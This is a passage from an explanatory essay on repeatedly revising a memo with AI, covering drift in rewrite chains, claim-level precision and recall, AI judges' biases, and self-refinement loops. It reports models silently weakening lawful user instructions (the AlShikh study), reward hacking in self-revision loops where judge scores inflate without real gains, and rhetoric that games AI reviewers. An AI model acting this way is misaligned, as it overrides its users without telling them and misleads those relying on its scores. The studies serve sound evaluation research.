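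The outcome depended mainly on how the model chose its words. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable next word, so the same sentence always leads to the same rewrite. Once an earlier version comes back, the chain repeats forever. One small model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Another soon alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". It lost the "we" in the first round and never recovered it, which shows that a text that has settled into a loop isn't necessarily close to the original.

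With sampling, which adds randomness to word choice, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. The researchers also used sampling to test GPT-4o mini on 450 whole paragraphs. A paragraph rarely came back word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did. Alternating between two models produced more variety than using one, but some sentences still came back. All the models in the main experiments were small and are now old, so the logic of greedy decoding is more likely to carry over to current models than the exact counts.

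Saba and Skiena (2025) did something similar with translation in *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*. When one model repeatedly translated sentences into another language and back, an automatic quality score fell at first and then levelled off. The score fell fastest when three models took turns. This is likely because a model changes little of the wording it has already produced, while the next model tends to word things differently.

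Saba and Skiena used these chains to train a program that judges translations, on the assumption that each round is worse than the one before. The program wasn't trained directly on human ratings, although its training scores came from another program that had learned from them. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.396 with human experts' ratings, compared with 0.348 and 0.475 for two established programs. The assumption is sensible for translation, which is supposed to preserve the text, although it becomes doubtful once a chain levels off. It can't be carried over to revision. Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed the opposite, that the later version was better, when they trained their reward model on paragraphs that experts had edited. Each assumption depends on knowing who made the changes and why, so the manager can't tell which one applies from the order of her eleven drafts.

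DELEGATE-52 supports the same conclusion as the translation chains. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-5.4's final score was about 87 when it repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times, but about 67 when it worked through a variety of edits. A repeated edit does most of its damage early, while each new kind of edit can introduce new errors. With varied edits, GPT-5.4's score fell more slowly over time, but it was below 60 after 100 interactions and still falling.

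*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that long chains needn't do harm. Strong models passed information along a chain with instructions to relay it faithfully, and after six steps recall was still at least 97.3 percent in every message format tested. The paper concludes that a chain collapses only if the models are weak or their job is to transform the content. The manager uses one system and makes the same request each time, which favours stability, but "improve this memo" is a request to transform the content.

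### Checking claims in both directions

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, used a method that suits a memo better than round trips or similarity scores. They had small models rewrite hospital notes once, then used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5, to split a sample of the originals and rewrites into single factual claims and compare them. This gives two numbers:

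precision = claims in the new text that the old text supports ÷ all claims in the new text

recall = claims in the old text that the new text supports ÷ all claims in the old text

Low precision means the rewrite added or altered something, and low recall means it lost something. On notes of more than 2,000 words, a small Llama model had a precision of 0.904 but a recall of 0.309. A doctor who checked every statement in such a rewrite against the original would find about nine in ten correct, and might not notice that more than two thirds of the original's claims were missing.

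Having the model rewrite long notes in pieces of about 150 words raised recall to 0.794 but lowered precision to 0.868. The model had less text to track at once, but it also had less context and filled gaps with plausible inventions. Some errors in the rewrites were dangerous, such as treating a blood pressure reading as a breathing rate.

The missing details mattered for assigning detailed diagnostic codes, where programs trained on the rewritten notes scored 4 to 10 percent lower than programs trained on the originals. The two groups predicted deaths in hospital about equally well.

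The manager can do this by hand. Suppose draft 0 makes 20 claims and draft 10 makes 12. If draft 0 supports 11 of those 12, precision is 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92. If draft 10 supports 10 of the original 20, recall is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50. Both measures are necessary because each can miss changes that the other catches. Changing "roughly $40,000" to "exactly $40,000" lowers precision, because the original doesn't support the exact figure. But recall may not change, because a literal-minded checker could count a cost of exactly $40,000 as roughly $40,000. If the AI system deleted the estimate altogether, only recall would fall.

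The list of differences matters more than the totals, because dropping a remark about the weather lowers recall as much as dropping the Friday deadline.

### Changes the writer asked for

Comparing a draft with the original measures how far the text has drifted, but good revisions often include deliberate changes. Suppose that after draft 3 the removal firm sends a written quote of $43,500, and the manager asks the system to replace her estimate with it. She also asks it to cut the remark about the firm running late, because the owner might see the memo. A perfect revision would fail two checks against draft 0, while a system that ignored her requests and returned the original would pass them all.

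Round-trip tests have the same loophole, because a model that doesn't change the document gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check 12,409 steps to see whether the model had carried out the instruction. It had done at least part of what was asked in about 94 percent of steps, but only part in about one step in six. Partial edits are usually easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

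The comparison therefore needs a record of what the writer asked for as well as a copy of the original. *RevGuard* (2026) proposes recording this before editing starts, in a "contract" that specifies what an AI agent may change and what must stay the same. One language model drafts the contract, another reviews it, and ordinary software produces the final contract. The agent can't expand its permissions while it works. For example, an agent allowed to change only a paper's title would not be allowed to edit the abstract.

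For a memo, the manager only needs a short list of the claims that must survive, which she updates whenever she asks for a change. She can then sort the differences between draft 0 and draft 10 into those she requested, those she didn't request but doesn't mind, and those that lose something she needs. A program can help find the differences, but telling the last two groups apart takes someone who knows what the memo is for.

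Unrequested changes aren't always accidental. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business tasks with clear, lawful instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8 percent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, about three quarters of the replies were admissions that the model had substituted its own judgement. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it made a change, but the changes themselves are documented.

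These are recent and very capable models, so this kind of check may still be needed as models improve. Some of the changes may have been sensible, and a lawyer might have advised the same. But a user can reject a change only if she knows about it. If the system had included a note that it softened the payment terms, the draft would have been much less of a problem, even though it would have differed just as much from the request.

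A draft can also keep every claim and still be bad. If the AI system rewrote the memo in the style of an insurance policy and kept all 20 claims, precision and recall would both be 1, but the directors might stop reading halfway through. If the $40,000 was wrong in draft 0, a faithful revision would still contain the mistake. Comparing the drafts before recruiting readers makes sense because a missing "roughly" takes a few minutes to find and restore, and the readers can then spend their time judging whether the memo is any good.

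## AI judges and how well they stand in for people

Testing every draft of a long revision chain on people can cost thousands of dollars. An AI judge can compare all 55 pairs among the manager's eleven drafts in a few minutes for very little money. It can also start each comparison with no memory of the last, so it can read the same draft fifty times without getting used to it. But it is only useful if its verdicts usually match those her directors would give.

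### Setting up a judge

The manager first tells the model who will read the memo, what they need it for and how to answer. She might write that the readers are directors who have two minutes and must decide by Friday, then ask whether draft X or draft Y would serve them better, or whether there is no real difference. She could instead have it score each draft separately on a rubric. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o was right 90.5 percent of the time when comparing two answers and 88.0 percent when scoring them separately. Smaller models tended to do better with separate scores. These differences are small, so she can choose the format that suits her question, which is about two drafts.

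Many AI judges have to give reasons before a verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each model received the criteria, a news article and its summary, and wrote a justification along with a rating from 1 to 5. Writing the reasons first makes the model work through the text before it gives a verdict. But the reasons may leave out what actually determined the verdict, as they did when Marioriyad and colleagues put false dates on creative texts.

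The manager then shows the judge each pair again in a new session with the order reversed, and counts a win only if the same draft wins both times. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. She can run each comparison five times and take the majority, but this reduces only the random part of the error. She can also add models from other companies and combine their votes to reduce the effect of one model's fixed biases.

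### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Reversing the order measures it. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of drafts in both orders, with these results:

| Verdicts across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The newer draft wins both times | 40 |
| The older draft wins both times | 25 |
| Whichever draft comes first wins | 30 |
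| Whichever draft comes second wins | 5 |

The newer draft would have won 70 percent of the comparisons if the manager had always put it first, and 45 percent if she had always put it second. Over both orders, the judge chose the draft shown first 62.5 percent of the time. If the 35 inconsistent pairs count as ties, the newer draft wins 40 to 25.

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer or shorter texts regardless of what the extra words add. One can measure it by padding drafts with repetitive sentences and counting how often the verdict changes. Li and colleagues examined cases where a model disagreed with experts and found that Llama 3 70B had marked some longer summaries as irrelevant, while GPT-4 had rated summaries of one or two sentences too harshly. Both models are old, but the result is a good reason to test the judge one plans to use.

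Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers. GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90 percent higher than the other judges did, and GPT-4o rated its own 38 percent lower.

The other judges are an imperfect standard, however. If nine of them rate wordy answers higher, a tenth that writes wordy answers but doesn't rate them higher will seem to underrate its own work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus can be an average of shared biases, but when they adjusted each judge's ratings towards the consensus, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

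AI judges may also prefer AI prose whichever company's model wrote it. Meta has found that AI judges preferred AI-written sections. So if one company's model revises a manager's memo, a judge from another company may still be biased toward the revision over the original.

### A year of judging pupils' essays

No More Marking has used AI judges alongside teachers for about a year. In *The black box of AI assessment*, its director of education, Christodoulou (2026), reports that two people agree about 85 percent of the time on which of two pieces of creative writing is better. AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time, and they agree with each other more often than people agree with each other.

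The company also split schools between human and AI judges, and pupils' scores correlated from one session to the next about equally well under both. This shows that the AI judges measured something stable about the pupils. It could be the wrong thing, such as essay length, since pupils who write long essays in one session probably write long ones in the next. The AI judges' agreement with teachers makes that less likely.

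Christodoulou reads through the largest disagreements after each assessment. She says most happened because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. She has also tried to think of a way to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but hasn't found one. That is weak evidence that a revision loop wouldn't find one, because a loop can try hundreds of versions and keep whatever scores well. The company, which sells the service, says it still has work to do on resistance to gaming and on essays unlike those the AI learned from. For now, people make 10 percent of the judgements, enough for a human to see every piece twice.

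The 82 to 83 percent comes mostly from comparisons between different pupils' essays, and many of those comparisons are easy. Suppose 80 of every 100 pairs have an obvious winner and 20 are close. Two people who agree on 90 percent of the easy pairs and 65 percent of the close ones will agree on 85 pairs (72 + 13). An AI judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of the easy pairs and guesses at random on the close ones will agree with them on 82 (72 + 10), only three fewer, even though it is useless on the close pairs.

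Successive drafts of a text are usually close in quality. If quality and judges' errors roughly follow bell curves, 85 percent agreement on random pairs implies about 55 percent agreement on texts that differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the average gain in No More Marking's redraft project. The true figure could be higher, because people may find it easier to compare two versions of the same story than two different stories. The company would have to test people and AI on pairs of drafts to find out.

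### The Harvard study of referee reports

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used an AI judge to compare referee reports, in which academics comment on each other's papers. A Harvard service had paid outside experts to write 134 reports on 124 unpublished manuscripts. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the report they received as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote its own report on each manuscript, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the human and AI reports in both orders.

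Judging from the reports alone, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI report in both orders for 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI report in at least 132 pairs when it also had the manuscript.

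Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten random pairs of reports without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI report in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87 percent. With so few judgements, the plausible range is roughly 70 to 95 percent, and it should be wider still because the judgements reflect the tastes of only three editors.

The editors' verdicts are good evidence that people like them prefer the AI reports, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge. A judge that always chose the AI report would also have agreed with the editors in 26 of 30 cases. The four cases in which an editor preferred the human report are more informative, and GPT-5.5 apparently agreed with the editor in none of them, since it never preferred a human report in both orders.

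King and Worthington tested whether GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reports only because of their style or length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reports kept their advantage when a model rewrote the human reports in AI style, and when only reports of similar length were compared. King and Worthington also checked the reports' claims against the manuscripts. About 5.5 percent of the assessments of AI claims found an error (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9 percent for the human reports (152 of 956). This is better evidence of quality than the judge's preference, because a claim about a manuscript can be checked against its text.

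Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that the editors couldn't evaluate the reports' scientific depth because they had not read the manuscripts. He points to studies that instead asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger one, at the AI conference AAAI-26, authors preferred AI reviews in more categories but complained about nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI model generated the categories for comparing the reports, although King and Worthington had experts check them.

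Someone who hasn't read a manuscript also can't tell what a report overlooked. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 recently published articles and had four current models review them. The worst model caught 17.0 percent of the flaws and the best caught 60.5 percent. These figures don't show how many flaws human reviewers would have caught. They are compatible with the Harvard result, because a report can be clear and accurate in everything it says and still miss the paper's most serious fault.

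King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' papers improved after they received the reports. For revision, that is the result that matters most.

### Finding the bad texts

A judge of revised drafts mainly has to notice when something has gone wrong, and this may happen in only a few drafts. Li and colleagues tested this on AI-written summaries of news articles. Three people who had developed summarization systems had rated each summary on four qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating of 3 or below as poor. The results for GPT-4, one of the best judges in the study, were as follows:

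| Quality | Summaries that were poor | Share of GPT-4's "poor" verdicts that were right | Share of poor summaries it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 44% | 69% |

Overall accuracy hides these failures. A judge that approved every summary would have been right about fluency 92.9 percent of the time. From the table, we can infer that GPT-4 was also right about 93 percent of the time, even though it caught 43 percent of the poor summaries and the other judge would have caught none. This is why Li and colleagues measured performance on the poor summaries separately.

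The models in this study are obsolete, but they did better than the paid online workers who rated the same summaries. Current models probably miss less, though newer tests suggest that they still have trouble with extremes of quality. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading systems graded more than 750 psychology essays and often misjudged the best and worst ones. They gave the same degree class as human markers about half the time. Human markers also disagree about degree classes, so a fair assessment would need to compare that figure with how often two of them agree.

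The Cambridge researchers say the systems rewarded style over substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, likewise found that AI judges mistook presentation for quality and sometimes reported flaws that weren't there. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an examining committee for a Polish appeal board read judgments written by AI and warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An AI grader's marks differed substantially from the committee's. Favoring presentation is a particular problem when judging revised drafts, since a language model can nearly always make a text look more polished.

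### Why more AI judges may not help much

Panels of AI judges became popular after a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, according to *Who judges the judges?* (2026). The study found that several smaller models matched human judgements better than one large model, at about a seventh of the cost. Li and colleagues point out that those tests used short factual answers. On summaries, a panel of three strong models was slightly better at finding poor texts than its best member. Its F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table above and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.02 to 0.03 higher on each quality. A panel of three weaker models did no better than its best member on three of the four qualities. The strong panel's gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose its members for their performance on the same summaries.

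A panel of AI judges adds less than its size suggests because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the same formula as for several people judging one memo, the ten are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28 percent of the researchers' comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better until they accounted for the shared errors.

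*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning and together provided about as much information as two independent votes. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member, and no way of weighting the votes could fix that. A panel of three different models is therefore reasonable for the manager, and any further money would be better spent on human readers.

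### One blogger against his grader

A blogger who drafts his essays with Claude found that an AI judge's choices can differ greatly from its user's. He had a model write one paragraph five times from the same notes and asked an AI judge to choose the best version. He thought the winner was worse than the paragraph he had started with. He then compared human-written paragraphs with AI rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90 percent of cases, while the AI judge chose it in only 5 percent.

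If a judge nearly always picks AI prose over human prose, reversing its verdicts wouldn't solve the problem. The judge can evidently distinguish the two, but it may not be able to rank five AI versions of the same paragraph. The version it ranks lowest might just be the one with the most mistakes.

The blogger replaced the grader with an ordinary program and a panel of AI critics. The program counted stock phrases and other signs of AI style from a fixed list, and each critic looked for only one kind of fault in the reasoning. A model then revised the paragraph in response. After six rounds, the count of stock phrases was usually close to zero, but the critics nearly always found another fault.

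He tested this on 40 new paragraphs, again blind. He clearly preferred the results to a strong model's single rewrite, and chose them over the human originals about half the time. With 40 comparisons, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so he could still moderately prefer the human versions. He was also the only labeller in both tests, recognized some of the human paragraphs, and had designed the procedure. The tests therefore show that the new judge suits him better, which may be enough for a blogger, but a company would have to repeat them with its own readers.

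Li and colleagues suggest that judges do better when they assess a text as a whole, which seems to conflict with giving the critics narrow tasks. In their study, models asked about coherence often criticized capitalization or factual errors instead. But coherence is a broad and rather vague quality. A critic that has to quote each unsupported claim is less likely to stray from its task, and a person can check what it finds.

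### When a model judges a model's edit

A model is likely to approve its own edits for the same reasons it made them. A different model with similar standards doesn't help much, because the reviser will already have avoided many of the faults that judge would recognize. Research on whether models are biased towards their own drafts is often circular in the same way, because it relies on another model to decide which edits are good.

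Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, avoided this by using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. They collected drafts that broke at least one instruction. For each draft, they found a small edit that the program confirmed had fixed the problem without breaking any other instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but was given only the task, the draft and the edit. Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

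Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3 percent of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The study found no evidence that models reject good edits to their own drafts more often than other models do, but it couldn't rule out a difference of less than about 13 points.

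Guey and Bougault acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. All four models rejected 14 to 18 percent of the edits to their own drafts, but outside judges rejected 9 to 44 percent, depending on whose drafts they were reading. Some outside judges may have been stricter, which would make the models that wrote the drafts look more open to correction than they are. Having every model judge every draft would fix this.

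The study also tested only good edits, so a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect record, even though it would be a terrible judge of a series of revisions. Checkable instructions also leave out style and argument, where other researchers have found the clearest self-preference. The result is reassuring about the narrow task of deciding whether to accept a concrete correction, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can tell that its tenth draft is worse than its first.

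The manager can use the same idea on a small scale. A program can check that "roughly" still comes before "$40,000", that the first sentence mentions Friday, and that the memo has no more than 500 words. These checks can't show that the memo is good, but they don't depend on an AI judge's ratings.

### Testing a judge without an answer key

Before relying on an AI judge, the manager's company can compare it with several people. Suppose five colleagues and the AI judge read the same 100 pairs of drafts blind. If two colleagues agree on 70 percent of the pairs on average, and the AI judge agrees with each colleague about as often, it is doing as well as one more colleague would. The pairs should resemble the ones the judge will face, such as draft 4 against draft 5 of the same memo, because a high score on easy pairs could hide guessing on close ones. The colleagues and the AI judge should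 all be able to answer "no difference".

An AI judge can agree with people perfectly and still miss the faults they miss. If all five colleagues overlook the missing "roughly", a judge scored on agreement with them will be rewarded for overlooking it too. Planted defects avoid this problem, because whoever plants a defect knows where it is. The company might damage 50 drafts, leave 50 alone and ask the judge which ones contain a serious fault, but it needs to count false alarms as well as hits. One of Hamroun's four models recommended major revision or rejection for every published article it reviewed, and a reviewer like that will score a hit on every flawed paper even if it finds none of the flaws.

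The defects used to test an AI judge should be well written, because an AI reviser is more likely to change "roughly" to "exactly" in a graceful sentence than to make an easily caught typing error. The test should also reword some of the surrounding text, because rewording made such changes harder for Kaliutau's judges to spot.

A series of deliberately worsened drafts can show how large a loss has to be before the judge detects it. The first version might omit the cost estimate, the second might also bury the deadline, and the third might also omit the reason for waiting. Each version has all the faults of the one before it plus one more, so we know their order from best to worst. If the judge reliably picks the original over the third version but does no better than chance between neighbouring versions, it may be able to compare draft 10 with draft 0, but it shouldn't be used to choose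 between draft 9 and draft 10.

The company should also test changes that should not affect the score. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes controlled rewriting as a way to measure how much rhetoric alone changes an AI reviewer's score, and warns against treating a higher score as evidence of better research. For the memo, someone could add confident phrases such as "it is clear that" without adding evidence. If the score rises, an AI system that revises the memo to raise that score may learn to sound certain.

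The easiest test of a judge is to reverse the order of each pair, but this can only rule a judge out, not show that its verdicts are right. A judge that always chooses the longer draft is 100 percent consistent and may still be useless. Consistency of 60 percent is barely better than chance, because a judge that chooses at random gives the same verdict in both orders half the time. Inconsistent verdicts are less worrying when the two drafts are nearly identical than when one is a badly damaged copy of the other.

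If the company uses several AI judges, it can test them all on the same trusted examples to see which errors they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method at this stage, before applying it to new texts. Choosing later makes it tempting to pick the method that favours the draft one already likes. The company should keep these examples away from the system that revises its memos, and repeat the tests whenever the judge's provider replaces the model.

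## What happens when an AI system revises its own text repeatedly

A biased AI judge does the most damage when another system keeps acting on its verdicts. This can happen in a revision loop, in which a language model criticizes a draft, rewrites it in response, and starts again with the new version. The manager ran such a loop by hand when she kept asking for improvements to her memo.

Self-Refine, a 2023 method, established the usual approach, in which one model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it without further training. Self-Refine reported that leading models of the time did 5 to 40 percentage points better with this method than with a single attempt. It worked well when the direction of improvement was obvious. In one task, the model had to make a positive restaurant review negative, and feedback to make it more negative changed the description of the food from "disappointing"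 to "utterly terrible". The developers compared such results blind, and preferred the refined version 75 percent of the time and the single attempt 21 percent.

On maths problems, where the model first had to notice its own mistake, revision raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Quality could also rise and fall from one round to the next. When a model invented acronyms for a title, its versions over four rounds scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The revision method therefore kept the highest-scoring version instead of the latest one, so the result depended on how well a model could score its own work.

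### Scores that rise without the text improving

In their paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested repeated self-revision with six models, mainly on translations into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its own translation, which produced a score between −25 and 0 (no errors). The model kept a revision only if it scored higher than the previous version.

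Over ten rounds of revision, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, but the translations showed no improvement in an automatic comparison with reference translations. A graduate student marked samples of Yoruba translations by three of the models, taken from the start and end of the process, and also found no measurable improvement. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end.

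One Yoruba sentence described mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation reversed the meaning, describing four healthy rats that developed diabetes. After two revisions, the translation still had this error, but "At this point" had become "Presently". The human score was −11 for both versions, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

Even an unbiased judge would produce some inflated scores, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose the original and ten revisions are equally good, and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the eleven scores will be about 1.6 points too high on average. But selection can't explain all of the inflation. Xu and colleagues also had models paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them or selecting the best result, and the models overrated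 the paraphrases more than the originals.

The models did improve when a separate program marked their errors and rated how serious each one was. With this help, GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two revisions, and its human score rose to −1. But the program had access to a correct translation, and a memo has no correct version to compare against.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly revise 23 personal essays from college applications, and had people score the results. One copy of the model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy of the same model, the author, then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

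The two copies, the author and the judge, each saw either the last round or the last three, and the researchers tested all four combinations. This gave 92 chains for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4.

The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three of them scored each essay on the same rubric the AI judge used, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

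With GPT-3.5, the AI judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The AI judge's scores then rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the AI judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

For GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which human and AI scores both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. A likely reason is that a model can apply grammar rules repeatedly, while an essay can easily have too much vivid detail.

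In one of the published chains, a student describes setting up a choral speaking team and finding that most members haven't come to practice. The essay ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The AI judge asked for deeper reflection, so the author added two sentences after the joke about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge then raised the essay's depth score from 7 to 9, but many readers would probably prefer the essay to end with the joke.

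The next version in this chain repeats the previous one word for word, but the judge lowered the score for details from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8, and suggested adding more about how the student had inspired the team. A judge that must give feedback every round will usually suggest a change, even to text it scored highly the round before.

### Why the judge in the loop went wrong

Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could score these essays reasonably well, and something about taking part in the loop inflated its scores.

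The researchers think this happened because the author and the judge could see the same stretch of their conversation. The judge's scores rose above the human scores when both saw one earlier round, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers think two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly approves.

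Another possibility is that the judge gave drafts higher scores for being new, since its context showed that they were revisions. But a judge given three rounds while the author was given one also had this information, and its scores didn't rise significantly above the human ones. This evidence is fairly weak, because each combination had only 23 chains per model, and a gap can be real without reaching significance. Starting a new session for every judgement is still an easy precaution.

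Some newer loops omit this precaution. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI editor scores a story and an AI writer revises it. The editor is told that the story is a revision, shown the previous evaluation, and asked whether the new story is an improvement. The average score rose over the rounds and then flattened with all five models used as editor. The researchers say that models may favour their own writing but believe, after reading some examples, that the rubric reduced the problem, though Pan's GPT-3.5 judge also had a rubric.

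### What newer models improve

Newer models can make much smaller changes than GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, which are long obsolete. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with instructions to keep every claim and number. They measured each revision as the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version. With randomness in word choice turned off, the first revision changed about 6 percent of the text and the tenth changed 0.03 percent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, usually within three rounds.

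With the normal amount of randomness, the average size of the revisions closely followed a curve:

size of revision ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007

Here *t* is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second, and so on. The first four revisions should change about 6.6, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.1 percent of the text, and later ones about 0.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues suggest a stopping rule based on this pattern. The loop ends when two revisions in a row each change less than 2 percent of the characters and alter the word count by less than 3 percent. The rule needs no judge, but it only detects that the model has mostly stopped changing the text. Replacing "roughly" with "exactly" in a 500-word memo can change the meaning of a claim while altering less than 0.2 percent of the characters.

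Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the quality of the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts, and chose the tenth revision every time. Its average scores for conciseness were 3.9, 4.2 and 5.0 respectively. It is odd that the score rose more after the first revision than during it, because most of the rewriting happened in the first round. Either a few late edits helped a great deal, or the judge responded to something other than conciseness, such as the order of the versions. Human readers who didn't know the order could settle this.

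There is better human evidence on literary translation. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had models translate long literary texts and revise the results for up to four rounds. Professional translators then assessed more than a million words of output from four models, marking errors and giving an overall score out of 100. A simple request for a better translation changed the scores as follows:

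| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |

Professional translators preferred all four models' revisions overall, but the revisions mostly improved how the text read. Only GPT-OSS-120B's translations became more accurate, and its first translations had been much less accurate than the other models'. More elaborate instructions, with separate steps for research, drafting, refinement and proofreading, worsened the total error score that translators gave all four models.

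In a separate test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first and fourth-round versions of the same passages side by side. They preferred the revision for fluency in 76.5 percent of comparisons and the first version in 2 percent. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50 percent and the first version in 15.7 percent, although the error marking had shown a slight loss of accuracy. The two tests covered different languages, which may explain the conflict. Fluent sentences may also have seemed more accurate to people who saw both versions.

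These models seem to have rewritten the text generally, whereas human editors often look for weak spots. Tan and colleagues checked whether DeepSeek-V3's revisions targeted words in its first translation that it had generated with low confidence, and found that they hardly did. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged word, the changed word had the lower confidence 50.3 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

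The effect of revision depends heavily on which model does the revising. When the small Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, an AI judge's score dropped from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. When DeepSeek-V3 revised the small model's translations, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1. Writing a first draft with a strong model and then polishing it for ten rounds with a cheaper, weaker one may therefore make the text worse.

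These models had access to the foreign-language original throughout. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translation without the original, but with instructions to keep the meaning, the AI judge's accuracy score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 0.2 when the original was available. Revising a memo from only the latest draft is much like revising a translation without the original. The manager could include draft 0 and her list of essential claims in every round, as long as the judge doesn't learn which version is older.

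### Do people revise better?

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared second attempts by people and models. In one task, both read a film review and guessed the rating from 1 to 10 its writer gave. In another, they matched answers to maths questions with the reasoning behind them. In each task, they were then shown an earlier answer and could keep or change it.

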